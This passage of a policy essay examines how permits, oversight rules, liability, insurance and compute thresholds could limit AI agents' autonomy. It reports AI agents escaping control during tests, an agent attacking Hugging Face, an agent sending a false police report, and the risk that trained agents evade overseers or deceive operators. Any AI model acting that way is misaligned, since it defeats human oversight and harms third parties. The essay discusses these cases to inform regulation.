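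The permits do, however, lead to more autonomy for a company that can produce the evidence. The rules set out what it must show, and once it has done so, officials have limited grounds for refusing. When Waymo applied to expand its service, San Diego's public transport agency objected that the cars could block its trams and harm the taxi trade, and argued that local governments should have a say. The Commission's staff ruled that these objections were outside the scope of the review. In an earlier decision, the Commission had refused to give cities a veto.

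Driverless services also create supporters. The Commission received 29 responses in favour of the expansion and two protests. Those in favour included organisations of blind people and of cyclists, as well as Mothers Against Drunk Driving. A legislature that now tried to require a human driver in every car again would face opposition that barely existed in 2014.

California therefore limited autonomy only until companies could show that their cars were safe, as the rules intended. A narrow-AI equilibrium would need a limit that lasts even after agents become reliable. The operational design domain could help, because even a car that passes every test is permitted only to drive, and only in approved places. A similar permit for office software might let an agent pay invoices without supervision but forbid it to sign contracts or write code. That would keep each product narrow while allowing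 it a lot of autonomy.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act gives developers no way to get an AI therapist approved, even with evidence that patients recover.

The Act also limits how licensed therapists use AI. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to transcribe or analyse recorded sessions if the client consents in writing.

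The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The deterrent effect depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose an app earns $240 a year from each of 5,000 users in the state, or $1.2 million in total. The maximum penalty would be $10,000, less than 1% of that revenue, if the department treated the whole service as one violation, but $50 million if it treated each user as a separate violation.

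The early effects were changes companies made to their products, not fines. In *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (2025), the Associated Press reported that Ash, a mental health app, had blocked users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and began calling it a chatbot for self-care.

The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot sold as a general assistant is therefore more likely to fall outside the law than an app designed for depression, even if a user tells both the same thing. The ban protects human therapists from products that call themselves therapists, but it gives general systems an advantage over narrow ones, much as device law does for health advice.

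### What the EU requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes another approach to high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. It lets the system act but requires its developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
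- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

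Article 14 doesn't otherwise require a person to approve each decision. A recruiter could let an agent reject 500 applicants and review the results afterwards, as long as this level of oversight suits the risk and the recruiter can detect and reverse mistakes. The article therefore makes autonomy more burdensome without limiting how much a system may have, although privacy law separately restricts some fully automated decisions. Legislators have postponed the article along with the other high-risk duties.

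Agents make this kind of oversight harder. A recruiter can compare a single score with an applicant's CV, but an agent may take dozens of steps, each depending on the one before, before anyone sees a result. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach appears ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, could teach an agent to evade its overseer. They also found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

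### Whether people correct the machine

A human overseer adds little safety if they approve whatever the system recommends. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of computer advice, mostly in medicine. In its pooled results, wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26 percent more likely than no advice did.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 percent.

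People sometimes resist bad advice from a program. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made a program display some incorrect risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. One likely reason is that they could form their own opinion from the caller's account and the family's records. A person who has to approve one step in an AI agent's long task may have only the agent's own explanation to judge it by.

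*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people generally can't perform the oversight required of them. Green also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because officials may accept a flawed system if they assume someone is checking it. This objection is strong where the overseer has little time or information, but weaker for a simple, visible action such as a payment, where a person can compare the amount with an invoice.

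### Autonomy levels and certificates for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale for general agents based on the user's role. Applied to booking a trip, it works like this:

| Level | User's role | Booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the bookings and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
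| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but asks before risky steps, such as paying |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or stop it |

They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A developer could limit even a very capable agent to level 2.

The scale is the basis for autonomy certificates. A developer would give an independent body an "autonomy case", the evidence that its agent behaves acceptably at a certain level. The body would evaluate the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate in a given environment. One way to measure the level is to find the least human help the agent needs to reach a set pass mark. If the pass mark were 95 percent of trips booked correctly, an agent that scored 97 percent when a user approved each payment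 but only 85 percent alone would qualify for level 4.

These certificates resemble California's permits, but they would be harder to enforce. Police can see a driverless car on the street and impound it, but an agent runs on a computer, where a customer could turn level 4 into level 5 with a short program that clicks "approve" every time. The DMV can also use miles and collisions as a common measure of driving, and nobody has an equivalent for an agent that might book a trip and then edit a database.

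Institutions that agents depend on could help with enforcement, as hospitals do for medical devices. For example, a bank could refuse payment orders from any agent without a certificate. That might work for agents that make payments, but an agent that only writes software may never need a bank.

No country appears to license general agents by their level of autonomy. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit what agents can do and to define when a person must approve an agent's actions, but it is voluntary. The FDA's proposal to judge medical software partly by how independently it operates would come closer to licensing, though only for medical devices.

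### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a firmer limit because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. A chatbot's error harms nobody until someone acts on it, but an agent with access to files and accounts can act on its own error, and repeat it, before anyone notices. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people prevented a possible disaster by checking other warning systems.

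They object only to agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints, and they see benefits in semi-autonomous agents that leave people in control. Programming agents already write and run code, often for hours at a time. Whether a ban would affect these agents depends on which constraints count. If confining the agent to one folder and letting the user stop it is enough, most current products could probably continue. If a person has to approve each program before it runs, the ban would apply to one of the most profitable uses of agents.

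Driverless cars are the best counterexample to the claim that more autonomy always means more risk. Human drivers get tired and drunk, which is why Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Waymo's expansion. Waymo reported 6 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting even minor contact, and Hubbard notes that this was the lowest rate in seven quarters. But regulators gave the cars this freedom after years of measuring their performance at one activity. No such record can cover everything a general agent might do, so Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger for general agents.

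### What approval costs

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions could make agents unprofitable, depending on how many actions need approval. Suppose a bookkeeping task takes three hours by hand for a bookkeeper who costs $60 an hour. A narrow program that reads invoices costs $5 per task and cuts the bookkeeper's time to 90 minutes. A general agent does the whole task in 200 steps with $10 of computing. If a person must approve every step and spends 30 seconds on each, the task needs 100 minutes of labour. If only payments and deletions need approval, and the task has six of them, it needs 3 minutes.

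| Method | Human time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 180 minutes | $180 |
| Narrow program | 90 minutes | $95 |
| Agent, every step approved | 100 minutes | $110 |
| Agent, payments and deletions approved | 3 minutes | $13 |
| Agent, no approval | 0 minutes | $10 |

If the law requires no human approval, the agent costs $85 less per task than the narrow program, and the customer and the seller can share that gain. Having a human approve every step adds $100, which makes the narrow program $15 cheaper. Requiring approval only for payments and deletions adds $3, so the agent is still $82 cheaper. At 50 cents per approval, a law would have to cover at least 170 of the 200 steps to eliminate the agent's price advantage.

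A law that covers only dangerous actions may still be worth having. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, even though a second AI agent was acting as its chief executive. A person who had to approve purchases and gifts could have prevented much of this in a few minutes. But a rule requiring such approval makes general agents safer to use, and may therefore increase demand for them.

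Requiring human approval for every step would in effect abolish agents. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system partly as one that acts much more often than people oversee it. An agent that needed approval for each action would therefore become a tool again, however capable its model.

The rule would also be easy to evade. A reviewer who glances at each step for two seconds finishes all 200 in under seven minutes, which lowers the total cost to about $17. That makes the agent profitable again and removes most of the protection. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the typical problems of systems that keep a person in the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's programming agent let it run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users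 in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it to some extent.

An inspector could look for suspiciously fast approvals in an agent's logs, but a company could respond by making the agent's steps larger. If the agent combined its work into 20 steps, careful approval at 30 seconds each would take 10 minutes, and the total cost would be $20. The law would then have to define a step in a way that suits bookkeeping, programming and every other kind of work a general agent might do.

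A government would also have to consider the economic cost of requiring human approval. In this example, an agent that needs approval only for payments and deletions saves $82 per task compared with the narrow program, but requiring approval for every step eliminates that saving. Foreign companies without such a rule could do the same bookkeeping for much less, and domestic firms could send them their invoices. Driverless taxis don't face this kind of foreign competition, because a ride has to be provided where the passenger is.

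## Strict liability for harm done by autonomous agents

Under a liability rule, a firm may give its agents as much autonomy as it likes, but it has to pay for the harm they do. This raises L, the extra damages the firm expects to pay, in the firm's test. The legislature doesn't have to define a step or decide which actions need approval. But L may still be small, depending on what an injured person has to prove and whether the firm can pay.

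### One accident under three rules

Suppose a dental practice asks a general agent to reduce its heating bill. The agent gets into the building's control system and turns off the heating on a freezing night. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins $10,000 worth of furniture in the flat below. The agent's developer had run all the usual safety tests, and none revealed this behaviour.

Most American accident claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The tenant would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer or the dental practice neglected and that would have prevented the flood. The developer did what other developers do, so the claim against it would probably fail. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts look mainly at how someone carried out an activity. After a road accident, they consider whether the driver was speeding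 or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. They are just as unlikely to consider whether the developer should have released the agent at all.

Under product liability, a court looks at the product rather than the developer's conduct. The tenant would have to show that the agent was defective, perhaps because a safer design would have made it ask before using the building's controls. In practice, arguing about safer designs can be much like arguing about reasonable care. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

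Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers things like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If it applied to autonomous agents, a developer would have to pay for harm its agent caused even if the developer had been careful.

| Rule | What the tenant must prove, besides the damage and its cause | Likely result against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer neglected a reasonable precaution | Pays nothing |
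| Product liability | The agent was defective | Depends on whether a safer design was available |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Releasing such an agent is an abnormally dangerous activity | Pays $10,000 |

The rule in the last row would apply only if a court treated agents as abnormally dangerous, like dynamite. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* quotes the usual test, which is that the activity is uncommon and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone is careful. Using an agent may already be too common to qualify. Weil would apply the doctrine instead to training and deploying systems that their makers can't predict or control, which only a few companies do.

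In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, because some risk to computer networks remains whatever safeguards a developer uses. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a fast-moving field. But Porcaro admits that the argument might fail in court, since the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data. Physical damage, such as a flooded flat, would fit the doctrine more easily.

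### Why strict liability reduces use

Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) showed that the liability rule affects how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it ignores them when deciding how much to do. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents, so it gives up any activity that earns less than the harm it causes.

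Suppose an agent causes an average of $12 of harm per task, and a $1 check would cut this to $6. The firm will run the check under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it then uses the agent for every task that earns more than $1. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining $6 of harm, so it uses the agent only for tasks that earn more than $7. If it has 1,000 tasks worth $20 each and 1,000 worth $4 each, it does all of them under negligence but only the $20 tasks under strict liability. The $4 tasks would have earned the firm $3,000 after paying for the checks and cost other people $6,000.

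Choosing a general agent over a narrow tool is also a decision about which activity to engage in. Negligence law mostly doesn't address that decision, but strict liability makes those who choose the agent pay for the harm it causes, even if they used it with reasonable care.

The result works best for accidents that victims can do little to prevent. The tenant can't stop the flood, but a company can reduce the harm from cyberattacks by updating its software, and it has less reason to do so if it expects full compensation.

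### When the narrow tool becomes the better choice

Suppose a general agent saves $20 per task, while a harmless narrow tool saves $5. Each accident costs $10,000, and q is the chance that the agent causes one during a task. Under strict liability, the narrow tool is the better choice when

20 − 10,000q < 5

which means that q is greater than 0.0015, or about one accident in 667 tasks.

| Accident rate | Expected damages per task | Agent's saving after damages | Narrow tool's saving |
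|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $19 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| 1 in 667 | $15 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 in 500 | $20 | $0 | $5 |

An agent would still be the better buy if it did $10,000 of damage once in every 1,000 tasks, a rate that would alarm most people. The break-even accident rate also depends on how much more the agent saves than the narrow program. In the earlier bookkeeping example, the agent saved $85 more per task, so it could cause a $10,000 accident as often as once in every 118 tasks and still be cheaper.

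These figures assume that every victim collects. If only a quarter do, the threshold in the first example rises from one accident in 667 tasks to one in 167. Some victims choose not to sue. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for attacks like the one on his platform, but said his company was not taking legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

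Liability also gives developers less reason to stay narrow as agents become safer. A developer that cut its accident rate from one in 500 to one in 5,000 would reduce expected damages from $20 to $2 per task, and its agent would again be far more attractive than the tool. Weil regards this as a strength, since liability slows AI only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, but it is a problem for anyone who wants narrow AI to last after general agents become reliable.

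Critics worry that strict liability would deter too much deployment. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects that liability doesn't depend on how many people a system has helped. If an agent's research benefits people who never pay for it, the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, and may withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Leicht also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that strict liability could paralyse deployment because developers can't predict in detail what their systems will do. An advocate of narrow AI might welcome that result, while Weil would expect customers to pay a higher price that covers the damages if they value the agent enough.

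### The new European directive

Member states must write the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), into national law by 9 December 2026, the day it is due to start applying, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The original wording covered products that reach the market "after 9 December", which would have left out products released that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date in that phrase to 8 December.

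The EU's Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without proof of carelessness.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that this liability covers harm to people but not lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The tenant could claim for the furniture if the agent was defective, but the dental practice could not claim for its flooded equipment, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim either, because only natural persons can.

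The directive is closer to ordinary product liability than to the rule for dynamite, because claimants still have to prove a defect and manufacturers have a defence. A court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help makers of general agents, whose most worrying failures are those that no test revealed.

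The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people suing over AI harm prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring liability rules back. In Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament suggested that people don't consider dangerous products innovative, using the example of an exploding phone charger.

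### American law and the proposals to change it

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act against their makers' wishes. Members of Congress were drafting bills in October. That month, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argued that the law needs to change before AI companies will answer for what their systems do.

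States can act on their own because accident law is mostly state law. A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025 would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system. It did not become law that session.

Weil would go further. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. The proposal has three parts, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines:

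- strict liability for harm from advanced systems;
- compulsory insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities;
- punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, for risks too large to insure.

Courts could adopt strict liability by extending the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities. The punitive damages would probably need legislation. Weil notes that current law requires malice or recklessness for such damages and has no precedent for punishing a risk that never materialised. A legislature can also announce a rule without waiting for a case, as a court must.

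Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes reducing developers' liability instead. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises, and those that met the bodies' standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. This safe harbour would be open to certified developers whatever their models' range, so it would reduce L for general agents, whereas Aguirre's proposed safe harbours would favour narrow systems.

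### The November 2026 lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect customer data.

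The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every five minutes in the third quarter. If it counted a million misled customers as separate violations, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, though it may be hard to determine how much an internal test earned.

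California's argument is about poor safeguards, not about building general agents. OpenAI could fix the safeguards, satisfy the state and carry on.

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and AI that improves itself. The article also reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

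Their case also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages. To show that they have been harmed themselves, the groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents since July, including one in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A court would struggle to put a price on the detectives' time that a false report wastes, so a suit for damages might achieve little even if one were available.

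### What an injunction can do

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A company can pay damages and continue, but if it defies an injunction, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fines until it obeys. In the firm's test, damages add to L, while an injunction works more like a ceiling because it removes the general agent from the firm's lawful choices.

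A court can also issue an injunction before any harm occurs. A judge persuaded that a model might help someone make a biological weapon could halt its release, whereas a claim for damages would have to wait until someone had been harmed. An injunction also has the same force regardless of how much money the company has.

But even a complete victory for the nonprofits would not produce a narrow-AI equilibrium. They want to stop new models, so the companies could presumably keep selling the general agents they already have. The order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could catch up. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model when companies constantly update their products, and then supervise some of the world's largest research programmes. A court may well prefer to order specific safeguards, which would again make general agents safer without moving firms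 towards narrow AI.

### Causation and delay

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove what caused the harm. Ball's *Where We Are Headed Part II* describes a start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's model. A struggling business buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and in a small fraction of its conversations it goes too far. The model's developer, the start-up and the business have all contributed to the harm.

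Joint and several liability is the usual answer. The victim can claim the full amount from any of the three, and the defendants then divide the damages among themselves. Porcaro suggests it for the user of a model and the company that hosts it. This would help the tenant, who could sue the richest defendant without knowing exactly how the agent worked. It would also give companies that supply models or computing a reason to refuse risky customers.

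Liability is harder to assign in other cases. Leicht expects agents that work for many users at once, or under instructions so vague that their actions can't easily be traced to anyone. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points to agents with no owner. Weil concedes that lawsuits deal badly with long chains of causes. If one laboratory publishes a model and its rivals respond by rushing out careless products, nobody harmed by those products could successfully sue the first laboratory. Weil thinks it will often be possible to identify the system responsible for more direct harm.

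Lawsuits are also slow. If a company expects to pay $10,000 eight years after an accident and values money at 10 percent a year, the payment is worth about $4,700 to it today. The accident rate at which the narrow tool becomes the better choice then rises from one in 667 tasks to about one in 310. Courts can reduce this effect by adding interest, but a young company may hope to dominate its market, or sell itself, before a court rules. Weil warns that if AI progress is very fast, early cases won't finish in time to influence the decisions that matter, which is another reason to legislate in advance.

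### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer has $10 billion in assets.

- Expected cost to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Expected cost to the firm: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

Strict liability makes the firm consider only 1 percent of the expected harm. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but the firm only $5 million, so the firm wouldn't buy it. If the possible harm grew to $10 trillion, the firm's calculation wouldn't change.

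This problem is smaller for the largest developers. Anthropic's owners, who hope for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, have far more to lose than $10 billion. But that valuation depends mostly on future profits, which might vanish in the same catastrophe. Liability is weakest against a small firm with a powerful agent, or a large firm that puts its agents in a subsidiary with little money.

Joint liability makes other companies' assets available to pay damages, though perhaps not enough. In a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that joint liability would raise the maximum payable damages by less than a factor of ten. In the example, the defendants together would bear less than $100 million of the $1 billion. If a catastrophe brought down the legal system, they would pay nothing.

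### Charging for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, courts would use punitive damages to collect some of the money for a catastrophe before it happens. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might manipulate people into taking part, and some of them might suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries would be small compared with the harm a deceptive system might do elsewhere. The court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same fault could have caused.

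That sum depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the earlier example, the catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance each year.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed each time | Can a firm with $10 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About one a year | $1 billion | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | $10 billion | Only just |
| 10 | 1% | $100 billion | No |

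In the last row, the firm can pay only a tenth of the award, so it bears about $100 million a year instead of $1 billion. That is better than $10 million, but the proposal works well only if dangerous systems give plenty of warning, and an agent that behaved perfectly until it had a chance to escape control would give none.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. A company could train its drug-trial system not to manipulate patients but leave it just as likely to deceive its operators. Weil acknowledges this danger in the same discussion with readers and wants courts to base the award partly on how closely the two risks are connected.

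The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the compensation for the patients' injuries came to $10 million, a $1 billion award would be 100 times that amount. Lawyers could argue that the ratio should take account of the harm the public was exposed to, but the courts might not agree.

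### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to buy insurance before they train or release an advanced system. If the firm in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, it would pay a premium of at least $100 million every year (0.1 percent of $100 billion), whether or not a disaster occurred. That is ten times its expected annual cost under liability alone. The insurer would also want to inspect the system, which would give a say to someone with no stake in releasing it quickly.

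Insurance depends on liability to work. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the idea that insurance alone could make companies bear the cost of harm. If the dental practice's agent floods a flat and the law holds nobody responsible, an insurer that covers the developer's liability has nothing to pay and little reason to charge more to cover a dangerous agent.

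Insurers are already wary of AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business's general liability policy may no longer cover harm from a chatbot or an agent. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

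If that is right, a law that required full cover for such risks would in effect ban the systems that create them. A weather model or a program that reads X-rays can cause only a limited range of harm, so an insurer could price a policy from its past errors. A general agent might do almost anything its tools allow, and nobody has the records to estimate how often it would cause harm. Compulsory insurance could therefore favour narrow AI much more strongly than liability does, and without a legal definition of generality. The advantage would shrink as insurers gathered data on agents and learned to price their risks.

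When insurers can't cover a risk, a legislature might cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act limits what the owners of a nuclear plant have to pay after an accident. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because it would compensate victims without making developers bear the full risk. He also observes that liability and strict safety rules together almost entirely stifled nuclear development in the United States. Since the cap reduced the threat from lawsuits, the safety rules were probably the main cause.

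## Compute thresholds and compute caps

The law can regulate AI models by their training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making them. It can set a threshold, above which a developer takes on extra duties, or a cap, which nobody may exceed. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, whereas an insurer has to estimate the harm an agent might do, which is difficult before customers have used it.

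Compute limits are an imperfect way to sustain a narrow-AI equilibrium because compute measures a model's scale, not the range of tasks it can do. A cap could block a very large weather model and still allow a small general agent.

### How to count training compute

One method estimates training compute from the rule of thumb in the EU example, about six FLOP per parameter per token. The other multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run in seconds.

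Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers. A training run using 100,000 of them at 40 percent of top speed performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. It passes 10^26 FLOP after 29 days and reaches 3.1 × 10^26 after 90. An inspector can compare this total with an estimate based on the model's size, so a developer who understates the size also has to explain how the chips were used during those 90 days.

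A law that sets a compute threshold has to define which compute counts toward it. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Without that rule, a developer could stop just below the threshold, call the model finished and continue training it under another name.

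Number formats create another loophole, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would close it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Developers would count both the operations performed and their 16-bit equivalent, and declare the higher figure. If an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one, a run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations is equivalent to only 0.75 × 10^24 16-bit operations, but the developer would have to declare 1.5 × 10^24.

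Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, does so for several leading models because their developers disclose too little to calculate it directly.

### Why regulators chose compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. Because compute is expensive, a high enough limit also affects few people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the largest training runs need many thousands of them.

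The chips also come from very few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record most new AI chips before anyone installed them, although China is building its own supply chain.

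Regulators who monitored only the best-known AI companies would miss much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. A company that trained a model with more compute than that had to report to the federal government on the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, so the order treated some narrow models as potentially dangerous at a smaller scale. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

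California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations (DLA Piper, 2025) and covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model above it. According to Mondaq, New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as smaller models made from such a model's output if their compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers.

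| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Companies training models above 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of general models above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
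| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of general models above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports for new or substantially modified models | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Both states require more of large developers. California defines these as companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must also publish a framework describing how they govern their AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute but switched to a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers there will have to publish safety protocols.

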